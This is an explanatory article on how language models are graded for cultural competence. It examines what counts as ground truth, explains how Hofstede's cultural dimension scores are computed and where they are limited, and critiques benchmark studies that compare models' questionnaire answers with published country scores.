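# Whose culture counts as ground truth when AI systems are tested for cultural competence

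## What makes an AI's answer culturally right?

In AI research, cultural competence is a system's ability to respond well to a person in a given cultural setting. People in many countries now ask AI systems about manners, family, work and religion, and advice that suits one society can go badly wrong in another. Researchers test for cultural competence by comparing a system's replies with a reference, which may be a country's score on some scale, the results of a national survey, or an answer key that annotators wrote. A reply is right or wrong only relative to that reference, so the test results depend heavily on where the reference came from.

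*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) describes someone who prefers honesty asking a chatbot whether to correct a coworker in public, in a place where the local norm favours indirect feedback. It is hard to say whether the chatbot should recommend speaking up or holding back, because the person's preference conflicts with the local norm.

The chatbot is a language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions. Researchers compare such models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the replies. The ground truth is whatever answer or score the benchmark treats as correct.

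An answer key that allows only one answer per question works for arithmetic. Seventeen times twenty-four is 408 in Seoul and in Amsterdam, and if two people disagree about it, at least one of them has made a mistake. But two people who disagree about how to treat a coworker may both be accurately reporting what their own colleagues expect. Or they may agree on what colleagues expect and disagree about whether to go along with it. Neither disagreement has to involve a mistake, but a key with only one answer will still mark somebody wrong.

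*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, a proposal from Google Research (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), calls questions like those in arithmetic "culturally agnostic" and questions that depend on culture "culturally laden." A culturally laden question isn't necessarily contested. One about the postures of Bharatanatyam, a classical Indian dance, has a checkable answer because the postures have standard technical requirements. Questions about table manners are harder to settle. According to Dev and colleagues, leaving food on the plate signals abundance in China but may suggest waste or dislike in Japan or the United States. A question about what it means can't be answered without knowing where the meal takes place. Even then, the same thing can mean different things to different people, depending on their identity and where they live. Dev and colleagues call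 this the "ground truth" problem.

### Three tests of one reply

Suppose the coworker's office is in Seoul, and a researcher wants to find out whether the model knows the local norm. *NormGenesis* (2025), a project that generates dialogues around social norms, includes a written norm for nearly this situation: in the workplace, people prefer gentle suggestion to direct criticism when pointing out a junior colleague's or peer's mistake. A grader can check the reply against that sentence. The grading prompt in *CURE* (2025), for instance, allows a pass only if the reply keeps every essential element of the ground-truth norm, including the action, whether the norm favours or forbids it, and when the norm applies.

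This is a test of cultural knowledge, meaning a system's ability to say correctly what members of a group do, expect or value. It does not resolve the user's problem. The training instructions in *NORMCRAFT* (2026) explicitly require the model to state the standing norm without judging the person or deciding what they should do. The user wanted to know whether to make a correction in front of other people, but the Korean norm concerns how to phrase it, so a reply could pass without answering the user's question.

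Another researcher might ask the model which course it would choose itself, then compare its answer with what people in Korea would choose. This tests cultural alignment, the degree to which a system's own answers resemble those of a chosen group. The reference is now a set of people's answers, which usually vary. If 70 Koreans in 100 would wait for a private moment and 30 would speak up (the figures are invented), a model that always waits agrees with the majority but doesn't reproduce the group's split.

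Researchers also have to decide what to ask people. Evaluators for *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for aligning models with values around the world, compared pairs of replies and judged which better reflected values common in their country and, separately, which better matched their own. The project preferred the country question because its sample was too small for personal answers to represent a population. That seems reasonable, but it means the reference records people's beliefs about their compatriots, which can be wrong.

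The user, meanwhile, wants advice, and giving it may take more than cultural knowledge or resemblance. A good adviser would want to know whether the coworker is senior, whether the mistake will do damage before the meeting ends, and how much the user minds keeping quiet. Perhaps the best advice is to raise the mistake plainly but in private, which respects the norm with little compromise to the user's honesty. Borah and colleagues describe two ways a model can fail. It can "over-culturalize", enforcing a general norm on a person whom it may not fit, or "over-personalize", treating the stated preference as sufficient and overlooking what people nearby expect. They assume no single ground truth for such cases, since following either the norm or the preference may be reasonable.

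Researchers can record what a model does in this position without deciding what it ought to do. *The Culture Within* (2026) uses five labels for replies to a person who has asked for a particular behaviour: the reply goes along with it, goes along with it but adds a caveat about custom, argues against it, recommends something else without objecting, or settles on nothing. These labels describe a reply well enough, but someone still has to decide which of the five should be marked correct, and more information about Korea won't settle that.

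A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. It might describe a norm accurately but then advise everyone to follow it, even when doing so harms them. It might answer as a typical Seoul office worker would but be unable to help a Dutch engineer in her first week there understand why a meeting went silent. So a high score for "culture" means little unless we know whether the researchers tested knowledge, alignment or competence.

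### Culture, norms and values

Scholars have never agreed on a definition of culture, but a working definition is enough for testing. Culture here means the shared pattern of behaviour, belief, custom and institutions by which a group lives. A norm is narrower. It is a group's shared expectation about how to behave in a certain kind of situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, typically visible in common behaviour that social pressure maintains.

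A value is a broad preference for one state of affairs over another, such as autonomy over obedience. Values give much less guidance than norms do, because someone who knows only the value can't predict what behavior it calls for. People in two offices may both value respect, but in one office that means telling a colleague frankly about an error, and in the other it means never doing so in front of others.

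People state norms with the word "should", so it is easy to confuse reporting a norm with recommending it. "People in this office think one should not correct a colleague in public" is a descriptive claim. Its truth depends on what people there expect, so enough interviews could settle it. The interviews don't settle "The chatbot should tell this user to keep quiet", which is a normative claim. If people in an office expect women to take the minutes, a model that can report this has cultural knowledge, but whether it should advise a woman there to take them is a separate question.

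Dev and colleagues warn that testing itself may reinforce an oppressive status quo if it rigidly rewards adherence to a community's dominant norms, since communities constantly challenge and remake their norms. Philosophers who think moral judgements are true only relative to a group's standards will handle the normative question differently from those who don't, but both need the descriptive facts first.

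### What stands in for culture in AI research

AI researchers have seldom started from definitions like these. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and found none that explicitly defined culture. Instead, the choice of dataset determined what "culture" meant. The survey calls these stand-ins "proxies". Demographic proxies specify a group of people, for example by country, language, religion or ethnicity. Semantic proxies specify a subject, such as food, etiquette or values. A single study can combine them, for example by testing a model on the festivals of one country.

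Region and language were the most common proxies for culture. Of the 90 papers, Adilazuarda and colleagues counted 37 that used region, 35 that used language and 17 that used both. Region is convenient because a country's name fits easily into a prompt and much survey data is sorted by country. Adilazuarda and colleagues grant that contrasting one region with a dominant, usually Western, culture is useful in practice for showing how poorly models represent everyone else, but they call it sociologically problematic because the West has as many different groups and practices as anywhere. The choice of demographic proxies followed Western debates about diversity and inclusion, so caste, which matters a great deal in India, got little attention.

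The papers also covered subjects unevenly. Of the 55 with a semantic proxy, 25 dealt with emotions and values, partly because ready-made instruments existed. One is the World Values Survey, which researchers have repeated since 1981 with nationally representative samples. Adilazuarda and colleagues found no studies on kinship, time or spatial relations.

In a typical test, the researcher takes a survey question, such as whether it is ever justifiable to claim government benefits to which one is not entitled, and asks the model what people in a named country believe. The survey results serve as ground truth, and the score is the model's accuracy. In another version, the prompt names no country, and the researcher compares the model's default answer with the results for several countries. Both versions can use the same survey, but the first tests the model's knowledge and the second tests its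 alignment. Adilazuarda and colleagues warn against confusing the two, because a bias in the default answers doesn't prove that the model can't answer for a given culture when asked properly.

By 2026 the definitions had improved. Dev and colleagues divide culture into what people produce, how they behave, and what they think, know and value. They define cultural intelligence as the ability to notice that a question depends on culture, work out which culture is relevant, and give a fluent answer for it. They also make a distinction close to the one between knowledge and competence, separating factual recall, which researchers can check against outside sources, from appropriateness, which usually requires human raters or a model that imitates them.

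An answer can be culturally inappropriate even when every fact in it is correct. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) gives the example of a model that replies in Korean with a literal translation of "Good question!", which may be grammatical but follows English conventions of politeness.

Even so, researchers still use demographic groups to stand in for culture. Dev and colleagues built their vocabulary of culture mainly through thought experiments about geographical cultures, though they expect it to adapt to religious or linguistic groups. One of their examples is nearly the same as the coworker case. A user asks how best to disagree with a boss in a meeting, and the model should ask for context, then recommend direct, factual debate for a Dutch setting and an indirect approach or a private moment for a Japanese one. The answer doesn't take the user's own wishes into account. Dev and colleagues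 place the question of which culture a model should follow, and when, outside the scope of their measurements. *ExCAM* (2026), which proposes metrics of cultural awareness, still relies on the proxies from the 2024 survey. Its annotators count a text as culture-related if it contains at least one demographic proxy, stated or implied, from which a reader could infer the group.

### Where the term came from

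Cultural competence was a goal for nurses and social workers long before anyone applied it to software. *Exploring the education in cultural competence and transcultural care in Spanish* traces the concept to Madeleine Leininger's theory of nursing in the 1970s. Gallegos, Tindall and Gallegos (2008), in *The Need for Advancement in the Conceptualization of Cultural Competence*, find that it first appeared in social work and counselling psychology in 1982, sometimes under other names such as ethnic competence.

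One of the most quoted definitions of cultural competence is a set of behaviours, attitudes and policies that fit together and let an agency or its staff work effectively across cultures. It was in print by autumn 1988, in *Focal Point, Volume 03 Number 01* (Portland State University Regional Research Institute, 1988). It became widely known through *Towards a Culturally Competent System of Care* (Cross, Bazron and colleagues, 1989), a monograph on American mental health services for minority children. Knowledge of other cultures is one of five elements, alongside valuing diversity, examining one's own culture, watching what happens when cultures meet, and adapting the service. Cross and colleagues also warned that their examples would not hold for every member of a group.

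Cultural competence has proved hard to define. Kleinman and Benson (2006), in *Anthropology in the Clinic*, complained that nobody could define the term precisely enough to use it in clinical training. Gallegos and colleagues concluded that it was a value-based perspective, poorly suited to prediction or measurement. Curtis, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Why cultural safety rather than cultural competency is required*, reviewed 59 articles and proposed replacing it with "cultural safety", for which patients and their communities define what counts as safe care. A benchmark needs the kind of measurable definition that these critics had failed to find. Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022) raised a similar doubt about AI in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*. They declined to make a perfectly competent system the goal, arguing that culture keeps changing and no one can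 simply encode it.

### The references in use

Researchers who test models anyway have mostly relied on dimension scores, survey answers and annotators' keys.

A cultural dimension is a scale, computed from survey averages, for comparing whole societies. The best-known set comes from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, and many other researchers use its terms. Dev and colleagues, for example, label their Dutch answer about the boss "low power distance" and their Japanese one "high power distance", after one of his scales. Researchers can grade a model by how close its answers are to a country's scores. They can also put scores into the prompt, as *PLURAL* does with nine dimensions on a scale from 1 to 7. In both cases, each score is a single number for a whole country, and someone has to decide what that number implies a person should say to a coworker.

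Survey answers keep more detail. They can show that a fifth of a country disagrees with the rest, which an average would hide. But large values surveys cover broad beliefs, like the one about government benefits, and were not designed as a guide to office manners.

An annotators' key matches the situation most closely. Annotators who know a place write down what people there expect, or approve someone else's draft, and the test grades each reply against the result. The Korean sentence about gentle suggestion is written like an entry in such a key. It is specific enough to grade a reply about a coworker, but it doesn't show how many people in Korean offices would disagree with it.

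## What do Hofstede's cultural dimensions measure?

Hofstede's country scores come from a survey of IBM employees in subsidiaries around the world. He took a job running the company's personnel research in 1965, and his team began with open-ended interviews so that staff could raise matters the researchers hadn't thought of. They then wrote about 150 multiple-choice questions on pay, working conditions, job security, and relations with bosses and colleagues. *Individualism and Egalitarianism Can Kill*, which uses the resulting scores to predict coronavirus deaths, reports that more than 116,000 respondents from 72 countries answered in 20 languages between 1967 and 1973.

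### From a staff survey to six dimensions

Hofstede, who had trained as a psychologist, began by comparing individuals. In *National Cultures, Organizational Cultures, and the Role of Management* (2011), he recalls struggling for a long time until he averaged their answers by country and compared the averages. Secretaries and engineers answered the same question differently, but the countries ranked in the same order whichever group's answers he used.

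The differences between countries might have been peculiar to IBM. From 1971 to 1973 Hofstede was on leave from the company and taught at IMEDE, a business school in Lausanne, where he gave his students a 17-item questionnaire that included IBM questions. The 362 managers who answered came from about 30 countries and worked for other organisations, yet the main differences between countries appeared again. *Dimensions do not exist* (Hofstede, 2002) describes this as the first outside check on the IBM results. It also addressed a concern about translation, because IBM's staff had answered in their own languages and these managers all answered in English.

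Hofstede sorted the questions into dimensions using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Each group becomes one scale. A country with a high average on one question in a group tends to have high averages on the others, or low averages on those that run the opposite way.

Hofstede ran the analysis on country averages and kept only results that were stable across the survey's two rounds. His book *Culture's Consequences* (1980) scored 40 countries on the four resulting dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Later studies of other groups, including airline pilots, civil servants and consumers, added more countries.

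The other two dimensions came from different surveys. In the 1980s Hofstede began working with Michael Harris Bond, a Canadian psychologist who had surveyed students in 23 countries with a questionnaire about Chinese values. Some of its questions contrasted thrift and perseverance with respect for tradition, and these became a fifth dimension, long-term orientation. In 2007 the Bulgarian scholar Michael Minkov published an analysis of the World Values Survey, which covers happiness and life satisfaction as well as work. He found a dimension that Hofstede adopted in 2010 as indulgence. Hofstede also replaced the long-term orientation scores with ones Minkov had computed from the same survey, because its data were newer and covered more countries.

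The first four of a country's six scores rest on the IBM survey and its replications, and the last two rest on the World Values Survey. A country's power distance score may therefore come from IBM employees around 1970 and its indulgence score from a national sample many years later, although both appear in the same profile.

### What the six dimensions cover

The current questionnaire is Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), usually called VSM 2013. It has 24 scored questions, four for each dimension, and six more about the respondent's sex, age, schooling, job and nationality. *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (Hofstede, 2013) defines the four IBM dimensions, and the questions show what each dimension's score is based on.

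Power distance is how far the less powerful people in a country expect and accept that power is unequal. In one question, respondents report how often, in their experience, subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. The more frequent the fear they report, the higher the country scores.

Individualism describes a society of loose ties, where people look after themselves and their immediate families. Collectivism, at the other end of the scale, describes a society where people belong from birth to close-knit groups that protect them in return for loyalty. When respondents imagine an ideal job, wanting enough time for their personal lives raises their country's individualism score, and wanting job security lowers it.

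Hofstede calls a society masculine if men are supposed to be tough and ambitious and women modest and tender, and feminine if both are supposed to be modest and tender. The survey questions ask how much people want recognition for good performance, chances for promotion and pleasant colleagues. Wanting the first two raises the score, and wanting pleasant colleagues lowers it. None of the questions mentions gender roles. Hofstede chose the name because this was the only dimension on which men consistently scored higher than women. Some recent publications call it "motivation towards achievement and success" instead.

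Uncertainty avoidance is the extent to which people feel threatened by ambiguous or unfamiliar situations. Hofstede had stress and anxiety in mind, and one of the questions is how often the respondent feels nervous or tense. Readers often mistake uncertainty avoidance for a dislike of risk.

Long-term orientation concerns whether people direct their efforts towards the future or towards the present and past. A country scores higher if its respondents think thrift is important. Indulgence is how much people gratify their desire to enjoy life, and a country scores higher if its respondents say that keeping time free for fun matters to them.

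Some of the questions have little obvious connection with their dimension. For example, one of the four for uncertainty avoidance asks about the respondent's health. Hofstede grouped questions whose country averages were correlated and named each group afterwards, so it is risky to infer advice from a dimension's name. None of the 24 questions asks whether one should correct a coworker in front of others, which is what the chatbot's user in Seoul wanted to know. The closest question asks how often people are afraid to contradict a boss, not whether they should contradict one.

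### How answers become scores

Hofstede first printed a Values Survey Module in his 1980 book, as a set of questions that other researchers could insert into their own surveys. Revised versions followed in 1982, 1994, 2008 and 2013. The owners' page for the latest, *VSM 2013*, offers it free for research and asks users to study the manual first. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022) reproduces the manual's six formulas, in which m07 stands for the mean answer to question 7, and so on:

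| Dimension | Formula |
|---|---|
| Power distance | 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C |
| Individualism | 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C |
| Masculinity | 35(m05 − m03) + 35(m08 − m10) + C |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) + C |
| Long-term orientation | 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) + C |
| Indulgence | 35(m12 − m11) + 40(m17 − m16) + C |

Every answer is a number from 1 to 5. On the questions about importance, 1 means "of utmost importance", so a high average means that people care little. Each formula multiplies the difference between two averages by a weight, does the same with a second pair, and adds a constant, C, which can differ by dimension. Subtracting helps when people in one country tend to call everything important, because both averages in a pair of importance questions fall together and the difference between them stays about the same.

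Take power distance, with invented means for two countries:

| Question | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| m02: how important is a boss you can respect? (1 = utmost) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| m07: how important is it that your boss consults you? (1 = utmost) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| m20: how often are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss? (5 = always) | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| m23: should firms avoid giving anyone two bosses? (1 = strongly agree) | 2.5 | 2.7 |

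Country A scores 35(2.6 − 1.8) + 25(2.9 − 2.5) + C, which is 28 + 10 + C, or 38 + C. Country B scores 35(2.2 − 1.8) + 25(2.5 − 2.7) + C, which is 14 − 5 + C, or 9 + C.

Three differences account for the 29-point gap. People in country A care less about being consulted (14 points), report more fear of contradicting the boss (10 points), and object more strongly to anyone having two bosses (5 points). The question about respect adds nothing because the answers were the same in both countries.

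The totals don't mean anything on their own, because C is "chosen by the researcher" (*Calibrated to Whom?*, 2026). If C is 20, the countries score 58 and 29. If C is 50, they score 88 and 59. The same answers make Country B look fairly egalitarian in the first case and fairly hierarchical in the second. The gap is 29 either way, because C cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

*CulFiT* (2025) mentions that a researcher can choose the constant to bring scores into the range from 0 to 100 or to anchor new data to Hofstede's old scores. Suppose country B has a published power distance of 40. Setting C to 31 keeps B at 40 and puts country A at 69. But if A has a published score of 80, matching it requires a C of 42, which raises B to 51. No single constant can match both published scores, because they are 40 points apart and the new results are 29 points apart.

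The range from 0 to 100 is also a convention. Leaving C aside, the power distance formula can produce anything from −240 to 240. Some official scores have been above 100. *Dimension data matrix*, the owners' page of country scores, lists a power distance of 104 for Malaysia and Slovakia and a masculinity of 110 for Slovakia. In 2014 the owners prepared a version with these scores cut to 100 for researchers who preferred a tidy scale. So a score of 100 doesn't mean that a country has the most power distance possible, and a country that scores 80 doesn't have twice as much as one that scores 40.

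Small samples make even the gaps between countries unreliable. According to *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), the VSM 2013 instructions set a minimum of ten populations with 20 respondents each. With 20 respondents, one person changing an answer from 1 to 3 moves the mean by 0.1. If the question has a weight of 35, the country's score moves by 3.5 points. A few unusual respondents could produce much of the 29-point gap between countries A and B.

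### Why the samples have to match

The owners let academics use the questionnaire for free, on conditions set out in *Research and VSM*. Researchers must first study one of Hofstede's two main books. They must use the questionnaire to compare matched samples from two or more societies, usually countries, but regions or ethnic groups are also allowed. They may not use it to compare individuals, occupations or organisations, or to study one group, such as a single country, by itself. They must also make their findings freely available to other academics.

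Samples match when the respondents are alike in everything measurable except nationality. The IBM survey appeared to come close to this because Hofstede could compare people in the same seven kinds of job at the same company. They didn't need to be typical of their countries. In his 2002 reply to a critic, Hofstede stressed that he had measured differences between national cultures, which any set of equivalent samples could reveal. Critics have doubted that IBM's employees were equivalent enough, but the same reasoning applies to other groups. If nurses in two countries are otherwise alike but answer differently, nationality is the most likely explanation.

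In his 2013 article, Hofstede showed what happens when researchers forget this. Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa had translated the 1994 questionnaire into Arabic and given it to 329 students from seven Arab societies at the University of Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates. When Fischer wrote to say that it had worked, Hofstede replied that he hoped they had matched groups in other countries. They had no such groups. Their article, "In for a surprise", compared the students' average scores with the published ones for the Arabic-speaking region and found that the two disagreed.

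The published scores came from 141 IBM employees who had answered around 1970. Hofstede thought the difference between their scores and the students' was to be expected, and that the surprise "would only have been justified if the scores had been similar". The students differed from the employees in occupation and had answered more than thirty years later, so nobody could tell how much of the difference was due to culture.

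Suppose the invented means for countries A and B came from nurses, and that students in both countries report more fear of contradicting superiors, with a mean 0.6 higher on that question. The question has a weight of 25, so students score 15 points above nurses in each country. The gap between A's students and B's students is still 29, but it is 44 between A's students and B's nurses, and 14 between A's nurses and B's students. Anyone who compares a new sample with the published scores is making one of these last two comparisons, usually without knowing which.

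This is why Hofstede warned that a new study can't be expected to reproduce the published scores, although it will usually reproduce the differences between countries. The cancelling depends on the assumption that being a student shifts the answers by about the same amount everywhere. If students are bolder than nurses in one country and more timid in another, matching by occupation won't remove the effect. The IBM secretaries and engineers provide some evidence for the assumption, since the countries came out in the same order for both groups, but both groups worked for one firm.

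The 2013 formulas also differ from the calculations behind the published scores. They combine four mean answers for each dimension. *Ageism Linked to Culture, Not Demographics* reports that the published scores for the first five dimensions each combine three to eight questions, some entered as a national mean and others as the percentage of people who chose a particular answer. So even a perfectly matched sample, with a suitable C, would not be scored in quite the same way.

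Hofstede complained that the Sharjah study had left out a comparison its data could support. The students all attended the same university, and each of the seven societies was represented by between 24 and 89 of them, so he regarded the groups as more or less matched. Syrian students scored highest on power distance and Egyptian students lowest. The questionnaire can support this kind of comparison among the seven groups, which requires no published scores. Hofstede also connected the differences with the course of the Arab Spring in each country, which seems a large claim to base on a few dozen students from each.

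The owners seldom revise the published scores, which they compare to climate data rather than share prices. Hofstede believed that people acquire their basic values from their parents before the age of ten, as their parents did before them, so national differences take generations to change. If he was right, a survey from around 1970 can still tell us something about how countries differ. Some people who work with the model don't consider the scores settled, and The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* explains a sharp drop in the American score for individualism after an update.

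### Why the scores describe societies and not persons

Anyone can fill in the questionnaire and put their own answers into the formulas. But its owners say in *Research and VSM* that the results "do not reveal your culture", because they would mostly reflect the person, and no one could separate that from society's influence. In 2018 Gert Jan Hofstede, Geert Hofstede's son and a co-author of the later editions of his father's textbook, was still begging readers in *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian* to spread the word that the VSM is not an individual-level questionnaire.

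The health question shows why the formula for uncertainty avoidance is unreliable for individuals. The question has a weight of 40, and its answers run from 1 for very good to 5 for very poor. If a Dane who normally answers "good" hurts her back and answers "poor", her score rises by 80 points, even though neither her culture nor her attitude to the unknown has changed that much. Averaging over many Danes largely cancels out such individual differences. The average may reflect something about Danish culture, or only that Danes are healthier or sicker than other people.

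The questions in each dimension are grouped together because, in the IBM data, their average answers are correlated across countries. Individuals' answers need not be correlated in the same way. In countries where subordinates are often afraid of the boss, people on average attach less importance to being consulted. But within a single office, the employee who is most afraid of the boss may be the one who most wants to be consulted. A scale that adds up the two answers makes sense for comparing countries but could be meaningless for comparing coworkers. Treating a country's score as a fact about one of its citizens is an example of the ecological fallacy, which means inferring something about individuals from a pattern that holds only between groups.

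Hofstede found that the dimensions also changed when he compared organisations. In the 1980s he and his colleagues studied 20 units of Danish and Dutch organisations. Hofstede reports in the 2011 chapter that people's values hardly differed between units, while their daily practices differed a good deal. The analysis produced six new dimensions, such as whether an organisation keeps tight or loose control over punctuality and formality. Comparing individuals would require different dimensions again, which he left to psychologists.

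Hofstede didn't think his national dimensions were the only correct ones. He compared the social world to a cake that people can cut in different ways for different purposes. At the start of a course he used to write "CULTURE DOESN'T EXIST" for new students, and he said the same of values and dimensions. He saw them all as constructs, which researchers invent to make sense of behaviour and should drop when they stop predicting it. As evidence that his dimensions did predict behaviour, he listed more than 400 correlations with outside data, including one between power distance and income inequality. How much such correlations prove is disputed, but people who treat a score of 40 as a measurement of a country, like its area, are claiming more than he did.

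### Schwartz, GLOBE, and tight and loose cultures

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz divides up values differently. He asks people how important each of 56 or 57 values is as a guiding principle in their lives. For a framework he published in 1994, he surveyed schoolteachers and university students in 38 nations. He uses separate sets of values for individuals and societies, two levels that users of Hofstede's questionnaire tend to mix up. His theory of basic values, such as security and self-direction, applies to individuals. To compare societies, he uses seven "cultural value orientations": embeddedness, hierarchy, egalitarianism, mastery, harmony, intellectual autonomy, and affective (emotional) autonomy. In *A 21st Century Assessment of Values across the Global Workforce*, Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) gave one of his questionnaires to managers and professionals in 50 societies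 and reported each society's scores on both the basic values and the cultural orientations.

Schwartz's societal scores, unlike Hofstede's, can also be used to describe a single society. In a note to users of his data, Schwartz explains that he centres the scores on the group's average for all the values in the questionnaire. A society's score for hierarchy therefore shows how much its people care about hierarchy compared with the other six orientations.

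GLOBE, a study of leadership headed by the American researcher Robert House, surveyed middle managers at local food processing, financial services and telecommunications firms in 62 societies between 1995 and 1997. It has nine dimensions, some of which share names with Hofstede's. For each dimension, managers described both how things are in their society and how they should be. A manager could report that a few people at the top hold power in his country and, separately, that they shouldn't. Hofstede's power distance combines the two kinds of answer, with one question about what respondents want from a boss and another about what they have seen subordinates do.

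The American psychologist Michele Gelfand studies how strongly a society enforces its norms, whatever they are. Tight cultures have strong norms and tolerate little deviance, while loose cultures have weaker norms and tolerate more. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* includes related survey questions about how often respondents confront others for inappropriate behavior and how often others confront them. Of the four approaches, Gelfand's is the most relevant to the user with the coworker in Seoul because it deals with norms directly. Even so, a tightness score would only suggest how much trouble she might get into for breaking the office's norm about criticism, and she would have to learn the norm itself from someone else.

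## How are the dimensions used to grade language models?

Hofstede's dimensions are convenient for testing a language model because they come with a free questionnaire, formulas for scoring the answers, and a list of country scores for comparison. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, chose them because the scores cover about a hundred countries, including some whose languages seldom appear online, and because numbers make countries easy to compare. The dimensions also give researchers a shared vocabulary for explaining their results. A single similarity score can show that a model's answers are far from China's, but separate scores can show that most of the distance is in long-term orientation, for example, so a developer knows what to work on. The approach also scales easily. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*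 (2025) applied a values questionnaire to ten models and 20 countries.

A language model isn't a sample of people, so researchers have to decide what counts as a respondent and what to compare its answers with.

### The Cultural Alignment Test

Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. In the main version of their Cultural Alignment Test, they instructed each model to answer as a person from the United States, China or an Arab country, a technique called cultural prompting. The model answered the 24 scored questions of VSM 2013 five times for each region, each time with a different seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. The researchers averaged the five answers to each question and put the averages into the formulas. They ranked the three regions on each dimension and compared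 the result with the ranking in Hofstede's published scores, which they call the "ground truth".

In another version, they name no country and ask the questions in English, Chinese and Arabic, treating the language as the model's nationality. This version relies on translations from the questionnaire's official site. According to *VSM 2013*, the owners post these translations as volunteers send them in, without quality control.

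Comparing ranks is sensible because the constants in the formulas can't affect the regions' order, and Masoud and colleagues didn't have Hofstede's constants. But with only three regions, a model could easily get the order right by chance.

The test compares two rankings using Kendall's tau, a statistic based on pairs of regions. Three regions make three pairs, and a pair matches if both rankings put the same region ahead. When there are no ties, tau is the number of matching pairs minus the number of non-matching pairs, divided by three.

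On individualism, for example, the published order is the United States, then the Arab countries, then China. Suppose a model puts the United States first, China second and the Arab countries third. It has the United States ahead of both others, as it should, but has the other two the wrong way round. Tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A model that picked one of the six possible orders at random would get these results:

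| Pairs in the right order | Tau | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2 in 6 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 2 in 6 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 in 6 |

If the model gives two regions the same score, only two pairs remain to compare, and the formula divides by the square root of 3 × 2, about 2.45, instead of by three. Tau is then 0.82 if both pairs match, 0 if one does, and −0.82 if neither does. A model can get a perfect grade on a dimension by luck one time in six. Tau has only a few possible values, and one changed answer can move a model down several of them.

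With cultural prompting, the averages across all dimensions were 0.11 for GPT-4, −0.39 for GPT-3.5 and −0.73 for Llama 2. Masoud and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 adapts to cultures better than the other two models. But a program that ranked the regions at random on six dimensions, without ties, would average 0.11 or better about 42 per cent of the time, so GPT-4's result is no evidence that it can rank the three regions better than chance. GPT-3.5's average is fairly low, but about 7 per cent of random sets of rankings would score as low or lower. Llama 2's average covers only five dimensions, and fewer than 1 per cent of random sets would score that low. Taken at face value, this suggests that Llama 2 systematically ranked the regions in reverse order.

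The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also depends on the settings used. Masoud and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with nine combinations of temperature and top-p, two settings that control how randomly the model chooses each word. Its average ranged from −0.39 to 0.39. They compare GPT-4's 0.11 with GPT-3.5's result from the worst of the nine combinations, but GPT-3.5 scored higher than 0.11 under seven of the others.

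The published averages don't match the published answers either. An appendix gives each model's mean answer to every question, so readers can recalculate the scores. Without the constant, GPT-4's answers give individualism scores of 91 for the United States, 0 for the Arab countries and −28 for China. This order is correct and should earn a tau of 1, but the results table has 0.33. On power distance, the paper ranks the United States first, the Arab countries second and China third. This ranking must run from lowest to highest, because the United States scores low on power distance. GPT-4's answers give −28, 25 and 70, which is again the correct order, but the table has −0.33. Correcting these two entries alone would raise GPT-4's average from 0.11 to 0.44.

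Llama 2's answers put all three regions at the same power distance, so the formula for tau divides zero by zero. Tau is therefore undefined, but the table lists it as −1. Perhaps Masoud and colleagues calculated the coefficients from a different batch of answers. Whatever the reason, the three averages are unreliable even as descriptions of what the models answered.

The masculinity formula contains another slip, but it doesn't change the order of the regions for any model. The manual multiplies both differences by 35. Masoud and colleagues multiply the second one, between questions 8 and 10, by 25 in both the preprint and the published version. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each gave the same answer to questions 8 and 10 for every region, so the second difference is zero and its weight has no effect. Llama 2's answers to the two questions differed, but its three regions come out in the same order with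 either weight.

### Measuring the distance to a country

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used the correct masculinity formula and a larger design. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and two versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek. Each model answered the questionnaire 50 times with no country named, then 50 times as "an average person" from each of six countries: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States.

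The researchers subtract a country's published score from the model's on each of the six dimensions, ignore the minus signs, and add up the differences, rather than comparing ranks. The total is the model's distance from that country. When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the closest of these, at 52 points, an average of less than nine points per dimension. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and the model from the French company Mistral was far from every country.

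Cultural prompting reduced the total distance from the six countries for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's distance, for example, fell from 1,037 to 792. The exception was Llama 3.1, whose distance rose from 699 to 962.

In the oddest result, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France when prompted as French, by an average of 72 points. Five of them were closer to the United States when prompted as French than when prompted as American. GPT-5 was one of the five, and the table shows its scores beside the published scores implied by Luther and Brown's distances.

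| Dimension | GPT-5 as French | GPT-5 as American | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 56.7 | 10.0 | 68 | 40 |
| Individualism | 92.4 | 88.2 | 71 | 91 |
| Masculinity | 29.4 | 67.9 | 43 | 62 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 39.2 | 32.7 | 86 | 46 |
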